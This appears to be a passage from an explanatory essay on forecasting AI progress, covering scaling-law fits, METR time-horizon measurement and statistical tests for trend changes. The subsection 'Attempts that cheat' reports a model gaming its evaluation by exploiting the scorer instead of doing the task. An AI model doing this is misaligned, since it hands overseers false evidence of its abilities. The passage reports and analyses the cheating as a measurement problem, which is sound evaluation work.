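In practice E is unknown, and researchers estimate it together with the other constants. The usual form, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, is often called the Chinchilla form, after the language model in the 2022 DeepMind study that popularised it. The standard procedure starts from a grid of guesses for the five constants. From each guess, a computer adjusts the constants step by step until the curve stops getting closer to the data, and the researchers keep the curve with the smallest misfit. (The misfit is an average penalty on the gaps between the logarithms of predicted and measured loss.)

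*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this procedure. It can miss the best curve, because each search only looks near its starting point. It also returns a single curve, even when very different curves fit almost as well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

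Scaling curves that fit the same data almost equally well can diverge widely when extrapolated. In a synthetic example with ten runs between 10^17 and 10^21 FLOP and 2% random noise, two curves of the form E + A/C^α, where C is compute, have misfits that differ by less than 0.12%. Yet at 300 times the compute of the largest run, the curves differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they imply for reaching the same loss.

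Finding out how far apart such curves can be requires checking every combination of constants. Mlodozeniec and Frei make this possible by rewriting the law so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted losses of the existing runs. A box of possible values has a lowest and a highest value for each constant. Using all the lowest values gives the lowest loss that any curve in the box can predict for a given run, and using all the highest values gives the highest. If the measured loss falls outside that range, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer end. The average penalty for these unavoidable misses is a lower bound on the misfit of every curve in the box.

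The search discards a box if this minimum is worse than the best curve found so far. Otherwise it splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, and the bounds tighten as the boxes shrink. When no remaining box can improve on the best curve by more than a chosen amount, that curve is within that amount of the optimum. A variant finds the highest forecast among all near-optimal curves. It always examines the box with the highest possible forecast next, and it stops when it reaches a box whose curves all fit well enough. To find the lowest forecast, it examines the box with the lowest possible forecast next instead.

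For the synthetic data, the search showed that every curve with a misfit within 1% of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10^23 FLOP. This range is not a prediction interval, and the formula that generated the data gives a loss of about 0.045 at that scale, far below it. The range misses this value partly because a 1% margin is very strict. With three constants and ten points, an ordinary 95% confidence interval includes curves whose squared error is up to roughly 80% above the minimum. The assumed form is also wrong, because the data came from two power laws joined at 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP.

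An analyst might have noticed that the form was wrong without a larger run because, judging by the minimum misfit, even the best curve missed the ten points by about 6% on average, three times the standard deviation of the noise. Mlodozeniec and Frei also designed the data to be ambiguous, so a value of 74.6 is possible but may not be typical.

Their results on published data are better evidence of what happens in practice, but harder to interpret. They used 149 runs from Apple, 81 from the open Delphi project, 123 from the Chinchilla study and 133 from Meta's Llama 3. For each set they fitted the five-constant law from 3,125 starting points, close to the usual number, and then looked for other curves that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest run, the most extreme of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed for a given loss. If developers' compute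 grew fourfold a year, a factor of 14 would equal about two years of growth, and a factor of 146 more than three and a half.

These ranges could be too narrow or too wide. More extreme curves may exist, because the extreme curves came from a local search. An exhaustive search would have taken too much computation with five constants. The ranges could be too wide because the standard fits had misfits between 2% and 180% above the minimum, and better fitting would rule out some of the alternatives. The ranges generally shrank when Mlodozeniec and Frei used more starting points. Their analysis also didn't account for how the losses would vary with the random seed.

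### The floor that small runs can't locate

Much of the difference between curves that fit almost equally well is in E, the floor that the loss approaches. A curve with a high floor and a steep descent can look almost the same over a limited range as one with a low floor and a gentle descent. The two separate only when the loss gets close to one of the floors. Lourie and colleagues tested this by fitting the law repeatedly to independent samples, each with 128 runs at 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters. The fitted curves were similar near the data, but their values of E varied greatly, and forecasts far enough beyond the data depended mostly on E.

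The uncertainty can reverse a practical conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two versions of the transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The older version places normalization layers, which keep the network's internal numbers in a workable range, after each main step ("post-norm"), and the newer one places them before ("pre-norm"). Pre-norm did better at every scale they explored. The fitted laws had post-norm overtaking it at some larger size if each version had its own floor, but not if they shared one. If a developer trained a huge post-norm model and it did worse than pre-norm, this would count against the assumption of separate floors but not against the rest of either law.

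They conclude that a law is most reliable near the data it was fitted to, and that researchers shouldn't choose between designs by comparing the final losses it predicts far beyond that data. Their test can also check any published interval. If curves fitted to independent samples differ by more than the interval allows, the interval is too narrow.

### The dispute over the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla study is the best-known case of confidence intervals that were too narrow. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed its data from the published charts and refitted the law. According to Mlodozeniec and Frei, DeepMind's reported constants fitted the reconstructed data poorly, and its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow.

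The Chinchilla analysis's intervals were too narrow because of a fault in its bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the existing runs and refitting the law to each. The spread of the refitted constants shows how much they depend on which runs happened to be in the data. In the Chinchilla analysis, the fitting program stopped before it had fully adjusted the constants to each new sample, so they came out similar every time. Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval that is ten times too narrow has the width you would expect from a hundred times as many runs.

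Anyone who had treated those intervals as the law's true uncertainty would have been too quick to say that later results contradicted the law. But a conclusion can hold up even when the constants fitted to the same data are wrong and their intervals are far too narrow. Later work that Mlodozeniec and Frei cite found the study's recommended ratio of training data to parameters fairly robust to the discrepancies.

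In 2020 researchers at OpenAI concluded that a model's parameters should grow much faster than its training data, whereas the Chinchilla study found that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues, later researchers traced the difference to choices such as which parameters to count, how long to raise the learning rate at the start of training, and how to tune models of different sizes. Two contradictory scaling laws may therefore both be accurate summaries of experiments that used different methods.

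### Extrapolations that came close

Scaling laws can still forecast well. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained about 1,000 language models and used them to develop a law called Farseer. In the Chinchilla form, extra data helps small and large models equally. Farseer lets the benefit vary with model size, which takes nine constants instead of five.

They then predicted six runs outside the range of the fit, including one with 25.1 billion parameters. Farseer's errors ranged from 0.26% to 0.72% and averaged 0.50%, while the Chinchilla form's errors averaged 2.68%. By the illustrative table above, with a forecast of 2.0, these average errors correspond to misjudging compute by a factor of 1.2 for Farseer and 3 for the Chinchilla form.

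Farseer's developers made that comparison, and a later test was less favourable. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, refitted both laws to the Farseer data with the same general-purpose fitting program. On seven runs well beyond the range of the fit, the average error was 2.43% for Farseer and 2.46% for the Chinchilla form. Farseer's error also varied more when they changed which runs went into the fit, with a standard deviation of 1.93 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for the Chinchilla form. Li and colleagues had estimated Farseer's constants in stages designed for its formula, so the accuracy they reported seems to depend on both the formula and the fitting method. A forecaster who adopts only the formula can't assume an error of 0.50%.

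Videau and colleagues propose a law of their own, which raises part of the Chinchilla form to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla form, and any other value lets model size and data interact. On the Farseer data, it did only slightly better than the other two on the distant runs, with an error of 2.31%. On a new set of models, the errors were 0.70% for this law, 3.98% for Farseer and 5.17% for the Chinchilla form. Those figures come from only three runs, and this time the researchers who proposed the winning law trained the models and ran the test.

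The choice of small runs mattered at least as much as the formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla form only to runs with either a small model or little data, its error on the distant Farseer runs rose from 2.46% to 9.82%. We therefore can't use a single error rate for all scaling laws to decide how wide the band around a particular forecast should be. The best guide is the error that the same formula and fitting method made on held-out runs at a similar distance from the data used for fitting.

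These successes are compatible with the wide ranges that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, because the best-fitting curve may forecast well even when others that fit almost as well would not. Delphi, one of their four data sets, is an example. Its developers held back seven larger runs to check forecasts up to 300 times beyond the fit, and according to the title of their report, the laws extrapolated that far. A good outcome shows that the chosen curve was accurate, but someone who had seen only the small runs couldn't have been sure it would be.

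### Benchmark scores

Scaling laws for loss hold much more often than "downstream" scaling laws, which predict scores on tasks such as answering science questions. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lourie, Hu and Cho that found that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On other tasks, scores stay flat before jumping, fall as models grow, or fall before rising. A better metric removes some of these irregularities, but not all.

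An S-curve shows how a sudden jump can arise from steady improvement. Suppose a test has four options per question, so that guessing earns 25%, and a model's expected score is

0.25 + 0.75 × σ(η)

σ is the S-shaped function from the time-horizon fit, and η is an ability that rises by one with every tenfold increase in compute. Three small models with η at −6, −5 and −4 would score 25.2%, 25.5% and 26.3%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone shifts a score by about 1.4 percentage points, so the developer would see no trend at all. Four more tenfold increases would bring the score to 62.5%. A straight line through the small models' scores would miss this badly, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

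One remedy is to forecast the loss first and then convert it into a score. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. When such a forecast misses, the measured loss shows which step failed. If the loss was as predicted but the score wasn't, the conversion failed, and the miss doesn't count against the scaling law for loss. The conversion becomes unreliable when developers change the training data, as they often do between generations of models.

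In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) build prediction intervals for benchmark scores, whereas earlier work gave single values. Their data cover 285 models from 170 families on 12 benchmarks. Each family has its own starting level in several hidden skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, and a model's skills rise from that level with its size and training data. An S-curve like the one above converts these skills into an expected score on each benchmark.

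To get an interval for an untested model, a computer simulates the model's score many times. Each time, it draws a plausible set of constants for the whole system, then a plausible starting level for the model's family given the scores of its tested members, and finally a score that scatters around the expected value. The middle 95% of the simulated scores form the interval. The interval includes uncertainty about the constants and the family as well as the scatter of individual scores, much as the formula for a straight line does.

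Every simulated score still depends on the assumptions that the same S-curve holds and that the new model resembles others in its family. Cai and colleagues treat a fine-tuned model, one trained further for a particular use, as belonging to a separate family because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict. A developer who changes the training recipe within a family could cause a similar shift, which the interval would not allow for. The method does provide a stated probability, so critics can count how often scores fall outside the intervals instead of arguing about single misses.

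### What a miss refutes

When a well-measured run lands outside a properly calculated band, we can conclude at least that one set of fitted constants was wrong. To check whether the form of the curve is wrong too, we can look at other curves of the same form that fitted the earlier runs about equally well. If some of them predicted the new loss, the miss doesn't rule out the form, and the new run helps us choose between those curves. Given the 14- to 146-fold ranges above, many misses far beyond the data will probably come from wrong constants rather than a wrong form.

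If no acceptable curve of that form comes close to the result, the functional form is probably wrong. Smaller runs can sometimes show this too. Under the Chinchilla form, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one, whatever the constants are. Videau and colleagues found that the benefit depended on model size across the whole range of the Farseer data. The errors were also too high in some corners of the grid and too low in others, whereas random scatter would have mixed them. This is stronger evidence against the form than one surprising run, because a poorly tuned model or an unlucky seed can't explain it.

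The claim that no stable law exists needs much more support. Mlodozeniec and Frei's synthetic data followed an exact rule throughout, yet a forecaster using the wrong functional form would still have missed badly. Poor experiments can also hide a law. Lourie and colleagues accurately predicted the loss at 268 million parameters from models of 4 to 34 million, although a survey of published work had concluded that laws based on models with 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. They tried 256 hyperparameter settings per model size. With 4 settings no law was visible, with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably, and with 64 a law appeared but extrapolated poorly. Critics who argue that there is no law would have to show that well-tuned runs keep departing from forecasts, and that several reasonable functional forms fail on runs that weren't used to choose them.

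Defenders of a scaling law also need new evidence after it mispredicts a run. They can nearly always fit both the old runs and the new one by adding a constant or two to the formula, but a good fit to a result they already know is weak evidence. The revised law gains support only when it correctly predicts the next run.

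## Errors in the measurements a forecast is checked against

Researchers can measure a language model's loss precisely, so a loss that departs from a scaling law usually indicates a problem with the law or the training run. Capability scores are less precise. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes, how long people take to do them, which attempts count as successes and what curve METR fits to the results. Changing some of these can shift the horizon as much as a year of progress does.

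### Models that outgrow the tests

To estimate a horizon, METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't. Lee explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on the model's horizon. In its *February 2026 progress report*, METR called the suite nearly saturated. When METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that spring, it could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR cautioned that even this figure was noisy, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

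Suppose the five longest tasks in a suite each take people 30 hours. On the logistic curve from the first section, with k = 1, a model with a 30-hour horizon has a 50% chance of solving each task, and a model with a 120-hour horizon has an 80% chance. The chance of solving exactly four is 16% for the first model and 41% for the second, so a score of four out of five is only weak evidence about which horizon a model has. If a model solves all five, these tasks put no upper limit on its horizon, because a longer horizon always makes that result more likely.

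The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's intervals are too wide even for older models. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. But a task suite may still distinguish two models whose intervals overlap. If both attempted the same tasks, an unusually easy selection would raise both horizons, so we may know the difference more precisely than either horizon.

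The post calls for new tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

### Task lengths that are guesses

METR had no valid measurement of how long people take on 29% of its 228 tasks, so it used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026). Long tasks are the worst affected. In a comment on Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the reanalysis described earlier, a statistician who works with METR estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured times. The same statistician had heard that, for some tasks with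 both an estimate and measured times, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average.

METR's averages also leave out people who gave up and might have needed much longer. ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Uncertainty about the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and METR would be underestimating how fast horizons grow.

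Even if human completion times were measured exactly, equal ratios between time horizons might not mean equal gains in ability. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

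Today's leading models are far above that range, but Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks could contain another flat or steep stretch. If a model were crossing a flat stretch, a trend forecast would seem to have failed even if the model's ability had improved at a constant rate. Gregory Lewis argues more broadly in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no measure of AI capability has a unit that always stands for the same amount of improvement.

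### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's response to the saturated suite. They added tasks that they estimated would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

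A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase per year. *METR Time Horizons* had already reported that rate when METR changed its task suite in January, so the longer tasks seem to have extended the trend without changing its slope. METR added the new tasks to existing ones, so this is weaker support than two separate suites would give. The update includes robustness checks and an appendix on estimating task difficulty. These estimates matter more than before because a horizon of a work week depends on the longest tasks, which are the hardest for METR to time.

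The January change shows why scores from different suites shouldn't be mixed. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. The new estimate differed partly because of the period it covered, since horizons grew only about threefold per year before 2024. But METR had also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so checking an old forecast of seven-month doublings against the new scores would have measured both AI progress and the change in tasks.

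The November update also tested judgement, which an automatic scorer can't easily check. METR's researchers rated new AI evaluations designed by models. They considered none of the designs useful, though they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

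These results show some improvement, but we can't calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Newsroom America reports that METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. We therefore have no series of scores for checking a forecast that AI will soon match researchers' judgement, and we can't use a longer time horizon on software tasks instead.

### Attempts that cheat

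In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed in how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, for example by exploiting the scorer instead of doing the task. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

Each of the three methods can bias the result. A model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out means assuming that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length, which would be wrong if models cheat mostly when they're stuck.

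The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. All three figures fall outside Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours, one below and two above. METR didn't consider the figures robust. A forecaster can avoid some disputes by saying in advance how cheating should count, but the result will still depend on whether evaluators detect it.

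### What an 80% horizon means

Moss disagreed with METR about horizons at 80% success, arguing that METR's figures were too high by roughly a factor of ten because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. The model in the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and k = 1, solves 80% of 15-minute tasks if they are all equally hard. But if a third are as easy as tasks one sixteenth as long, a third are typical, and a third are as hard as tasks sixteen times as long, the model solves 98% of the easy ones, 80% of the typical ones and 20% of the hard ones, an average of 66%. With this mix, its average reaches 80% only on tasks of about 4 minutes.

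Moss calls the 15-minute figure the "typical" horizon and the 4-minute figure the "marginal" one. The two are equal at 50% success because the easy and hard tasks cancel out. He prefers the marginal horizon at 80% because it describes a random task of a given length, which is what a user faces. METR had reported a horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Moss calculated a typical horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes.

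A METR researcher replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal one. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, including the unusually hard ones, so variation in difficulty already flattens the curve and shortens the 80% horizon. For the newest model in the comparison, apparently Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes, between Moss's typical estimate of 110 minutes and his marginal estimate of 5 minutes. Moss conceded that he had been wrong to call METR's method typical. He still denied that it was marginal, because he thought a marginal method would have to average explicitly over the spread in difficulty.

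The statistician who works with METR agreed that the marginal horizon was the right target, but had built a model that estimated it at about twice METR's values for recent leading systems. The statistician's results probably differed from Moss's because some task lengths were guesses. If a guess is wrong, the task looks unusually easy or hard for its length, and Moss's model treats the error as a real difference in difficulty. The statistician's model handled the guessed tasks separately. Moss accepted that this could explain why his marginal horizons were so short, and thought that any current estimate at 80% would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

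METR's main reply seems statistically right to me only if the fitted curve has the right shape, which we can check on tasks left out of the fit. Nguyen and Fithian did this with a score that, for an 80% horizon, gives a penalty of 0.8 for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and 0.2 for each success on a longer one. The two expected penalties are equal when the success rate is 80%, so a horizon that is too long or too short scores worse. Their models beat a version of METR's on this and all their other measures, but much of the gain came from AI systems with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The 80% horizons of the newest systems are still uncertain.

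A tenfold error that affected every model equally would delay the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at Moss's estimated rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's first figures for that model as 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. Critics who compared the 80% figure with a forecast that had predicted the 50% figure exactly would wrongly conclude that the model had fallen short of the forecast by a factor of more than ten.

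### Corrections and test conditions

In March 2026 METR corrected an error in its statistical modelling, which reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a little over a month of progress. This is small compared with the intervals around those horizons, but it could decide a bet on whether a model would pass a certain number of hours. Comparing an uncorrected horizon from February with a corrected one from April could also produce a false slowdown.

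Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and may manage its memory. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same day with a second harness, which used context-management features that OpenAI had designed. A forecast that a model would reach 90% by September would have been wrong with the first harness and right with the second.

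The standard harness is better for comparing models because it treats them alike, but a score from the best available harness tells us more about what a well-equipped system can do. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models inside Claude Code or Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools, even though much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from such tools. If that is right, a series with a fixed harness would miss part of the progress. But switching to the best harness partway through would add several months of tool development to a single point on the chart.

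The amount of computing a model may use during a test also affects the result. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a critical blog post, cites a June 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which models solved harder tasks when they had more tokens and attempts. A forecast of what AI can do "by December" therefore needs to specify how much computing the model may use, as well as the benchmark.

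### Benchmarks and real research work

Even a perfectly measured benchmark may provide little evidence about the work people care about. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. METR's tasks have to be automatically gradable, they don't involve other agents, and few of them require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers.

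Naam supports a similar criticism with data from inside AI companies. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks on their own. From March to October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

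Naam estimates from these data that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. Horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because specialists often work much faster than the generally skilled programmers who set its task times. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend suggests.

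A constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark and real work would delay a forecast of real work by five doublings, or about 18 months at the reported rate, but the benchmark would still show how fast real work was changing. If the gap keeps growing, the benchmark is misleading about that speed too.

We can roughly check growth by treating OpenAI's two groups of tasks as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges, and drawing a logistic curve through each month's two success rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, doubling every 19 months. The 80% values are uncertain because they are far below the task lengths in either group, but they are consistent with Naam's point about slow growth. The 50% horizon on real work, though, grew almost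 as fast as the horizon on the benchmark.

AI agents' success rates vary by type of research task. OpenAI reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run its models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the overall success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability.

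Naam's data count against some forecasts and not others.

| Forecast | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizons will keep growing exponentially | A reported doubling every 3.6 months on the new suite | Holds so far |
| AI will complete tasks of several months by late 2026, on a scale like METR's | A reported horizon of about a work week | Too high |
| AI will handle real research tasks as long as its benchmark horizon | Gaps of 33-fold and 41-fold at 80% success | Wrong |
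| Real work will improve as fast as the benchmark | OpenAI's success rates from March to October | Nearly right at 50%, doubtful at 80% |

The second forecast is Naam's reading of the original *AI 2027* scenario, and it misses even without considering real work. The third was a mistake about what the benchmark measured. METR and *AI 2027* had both warned that benchmark times could differ from real ones, as Naam acknowledges, so readers who ignored the warning are mainly responsible for the mistake.

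The AI Futures Project reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Naam that month, using METR's investigation of Anthropic to look at how much AI was speeding up research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the project's forecasters as saying that, if METR is right, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Progress can be behind the scenario on task length and ahead of it on the pace of research, because these are different quantities.

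The evidence for the speed-up has some of the weaknesses that Naam sees in benchmarks. METR warned that Anthropic's index covers easily verified tasks and might exaggerate the improvement, and that earlier progress might have been unusually slow. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own finding of faster progress, which came mostly from programming and mathematics. METR also said its estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

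Analysts also disagree about what caused the acceleration. Infobae reports that METR guessed AI accounted for about 80% of it and was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it. Better measurements of task length wouldn't settle this disagreement.

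### Testing a forecast against an uncertain measurement

If a forecast is about a model's true horizon, its test has to allow for errors in both the forecast and the measurement. When the two errors are independent, their variances add:

z = (x − m) / √(σ_f² + σ_m²)

Here x is the measured horizon and m is the forecast median, both as base-2 logarithms, so one unit is one doubling. The forecast has standard deviation σ_f and the measurement has standard deviation σ_m.

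Suppose the forecast's median is 8 hours, σ_f is half a doubling, and the measured horizon is 24 hours, about 1.6 doublings higher. Without measurement error, z is 3.2, and a sound forecast would miss by at least this much about 0.15% of the time. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.6 doublings, which makes σ_m about 0.93 if the errors roughly follow a bell curve. With that error, z falls to 1.5, and a sound forecast would miss by at least this much about 13% of the time.

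We should count measurement error only once. A prediction interval based on the scatter of past scores already includes the usual error in those scores, so we should add only any extra error in the new measurement. A forecast of the figure METR will publish, like Cotra's, should include measurement error from the start. We should account separately for errors that all models share, since averaging more models doesn't reduce them.

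A measurement reported as a lower bound should be treated as one when checking a forecast. Cotra's percentiles imply roughly a 77% chance of a horizon of 16 hours or more. If METR's "at least 16 hours" had still been the latest result at the end of the year, it would have fitted her forecast well, but it couldn't have shown whether her median of 24 hours was too low or too high. Treating 16 hours as the measured value would have placed the result near her 23rd percentile and wrongly suggested that her forecast was too high.

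The forecast and the outcome also have to refer to the same task suite, success rate, treatment of cheating and harness. If METR changes the suite before a forecast comes due, it can run some older models on both versions to link them. For example, if models near the frontier have a time horizon of 10 hours on the old suite and 8 on the new one, a forecast of 40 hours on the old scale becomes 32 on the new. This conversion works only if the ratio is similar for stronger models. If those models are too capable for the old suite to measure, nobody can check the ratio, and the old forecast may have to remain undecided.

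## Telling a change of trend from a temporary departure

A model can land well above a trend because its developer got lucky, because its developer made one large improvement, or because progress has become permanently faster. Each explanation implies different results for later models, so we usually have to wait for those results to choose between them.

### How long a change takes to show

Suppose we want to know whether time horizons are doubling every seven months or every four. The two rates are 1/7 and 1/4 of a doubling per month, so forecasts based on them move apart by 0.107 doublings a month. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 117 to 480 minutes. That is about two doublings from end to end, which makes the standard error about half a doubling (0.52). For the forecasts to be 1.96 standard errors apart, we need to wait

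1.96 × 0.52 / 0.107 ≈ 9.5 months

A single measurement this imprecise therefore can't distinguish the two rates at the 5% level until almost ten months after the forecasts part.

Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that we know the starting horizon exactly, that seven and four months are the only possible doubling times, and that the new model would lie exactly on its trend if we could measure it perfectly. Even with these assumptions, if the faster rate is right, the measurement has only about a 50% chance of being high enough to reject the slower one. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 14 months.

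With more models, we can tell sooner whether the trend has changed. If developers release one a month and the measured horizons scatter around the trend by half a doubling, six models are enough by the same standard, provided we know when the new trend began and at what level. If progress might also have jumped when the new trend began, we have to estimate the new level as well as the new slope, and we need eleven models.

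Measurement errors that grow over time can look like a change of slope. METR (2026) warned in March that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as models became too capable for its tasks. It had just corrected a mistake that inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a third of a doubling, and those of older models by less. If an error of that size builds up over a year, it changes the measured slope by 0.027 doublings a month, a quarter of the difference between the two rates above.

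### Testing for a break

The simplest test fits a line with a bend in it:

y = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is an index score or the logarithm of a horizon, t is the date, and τ is the breakpoint, the date when the trend is assumed to change. The slope is b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, so the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. The two lines meet at τ in this version. To allow for a sudden jump, an analyst adds another constant to the equation for dates after τ.

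A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. Analysts therefore penalise the extra constants. A common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + k × ln(n)

RSS is the sum of the squared misses, n is the number of models and k is the number of fitted constants. The preferred curve is the one with the lowest BIC. With 20 models, a bend adds two constants (c and τ), which raises the penalty by 2 × ln(20), or about 6. The bend therefore lowers the BIC only if it reduces RSS by at least 26%.

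Analysts can also judge a curve by how well it predicts data it wasn't fitted to. In leave-one-out prediction, the analyst removes one observation, fits the curve to the others, predicts the missing value, and repeats this for every observation. This penalises curves that bend to follow noise. But most of the removed observations lie between others, so the method mainly tests how well a curve fills gaps. To test forecasting, the analyst has to fit the curve to early data and predict what came later.

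All these tests produce too many false breaks if the analyst picks the breakpoint by looking at the data. With ten independent candidate dates and a 5% error rate for each, the chance of at least one false break is 40%. Neighbouring dates give similar results, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

Donald Andrews calculated in 1993 how much stricter the test must be when the analyst searches for the date of the change. If one constant may change at a date fixed in advance, the estimated change is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the analyst searches the middle 70% of the series for the best date, the threshold rises to about 2.95 standard errors. In the example with seven and four months, the higher threshold would lengthen the wait from 9.5 months to 14.

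Andrews's thresholds apply to long series without a trend, but AI series are short and steep. An analyst can instead find a suitable threshold by simulating thousands of series from a straight line, with the real release dates and the usual scatter, and finding the most convincing break in each. A break in the real data is significant if it is more convincing than 95% of these simulated breaks.

### The global-warming "hiatus"

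Climate scientists argued for years about a trend whose start date people had chosen after the fact. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally warm. Many commentators later claimed that global warming had stopped or paused in 1998.

The 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the warming from 1998 to 2012 as 0.05 °C per decade, compared with 0.12 °C per decade since 1951. It also gave the trends for 15-year periods with earlier starts, which were 0.13 °C per decade from 1995, 0.14 from 1996 and 0.07 from 1997. Starting in 1996 instead of 1998 therefore almost tripled the trend.

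Stefan Rahmstorf, Grant Foster and Niamh Cahill reviewed the dispute in *Global temperature evolution* (2017) and found no statistically significant slowdown. The data were consistent with steady warming since the 1970s plus short-term variability, and the variability before 2000 was large enough to produce the later slow years. A test of the pause has to use the probability that some period in the record would look this slow by chance, which is much higher than the probability for a period starting in a year named beforehand.

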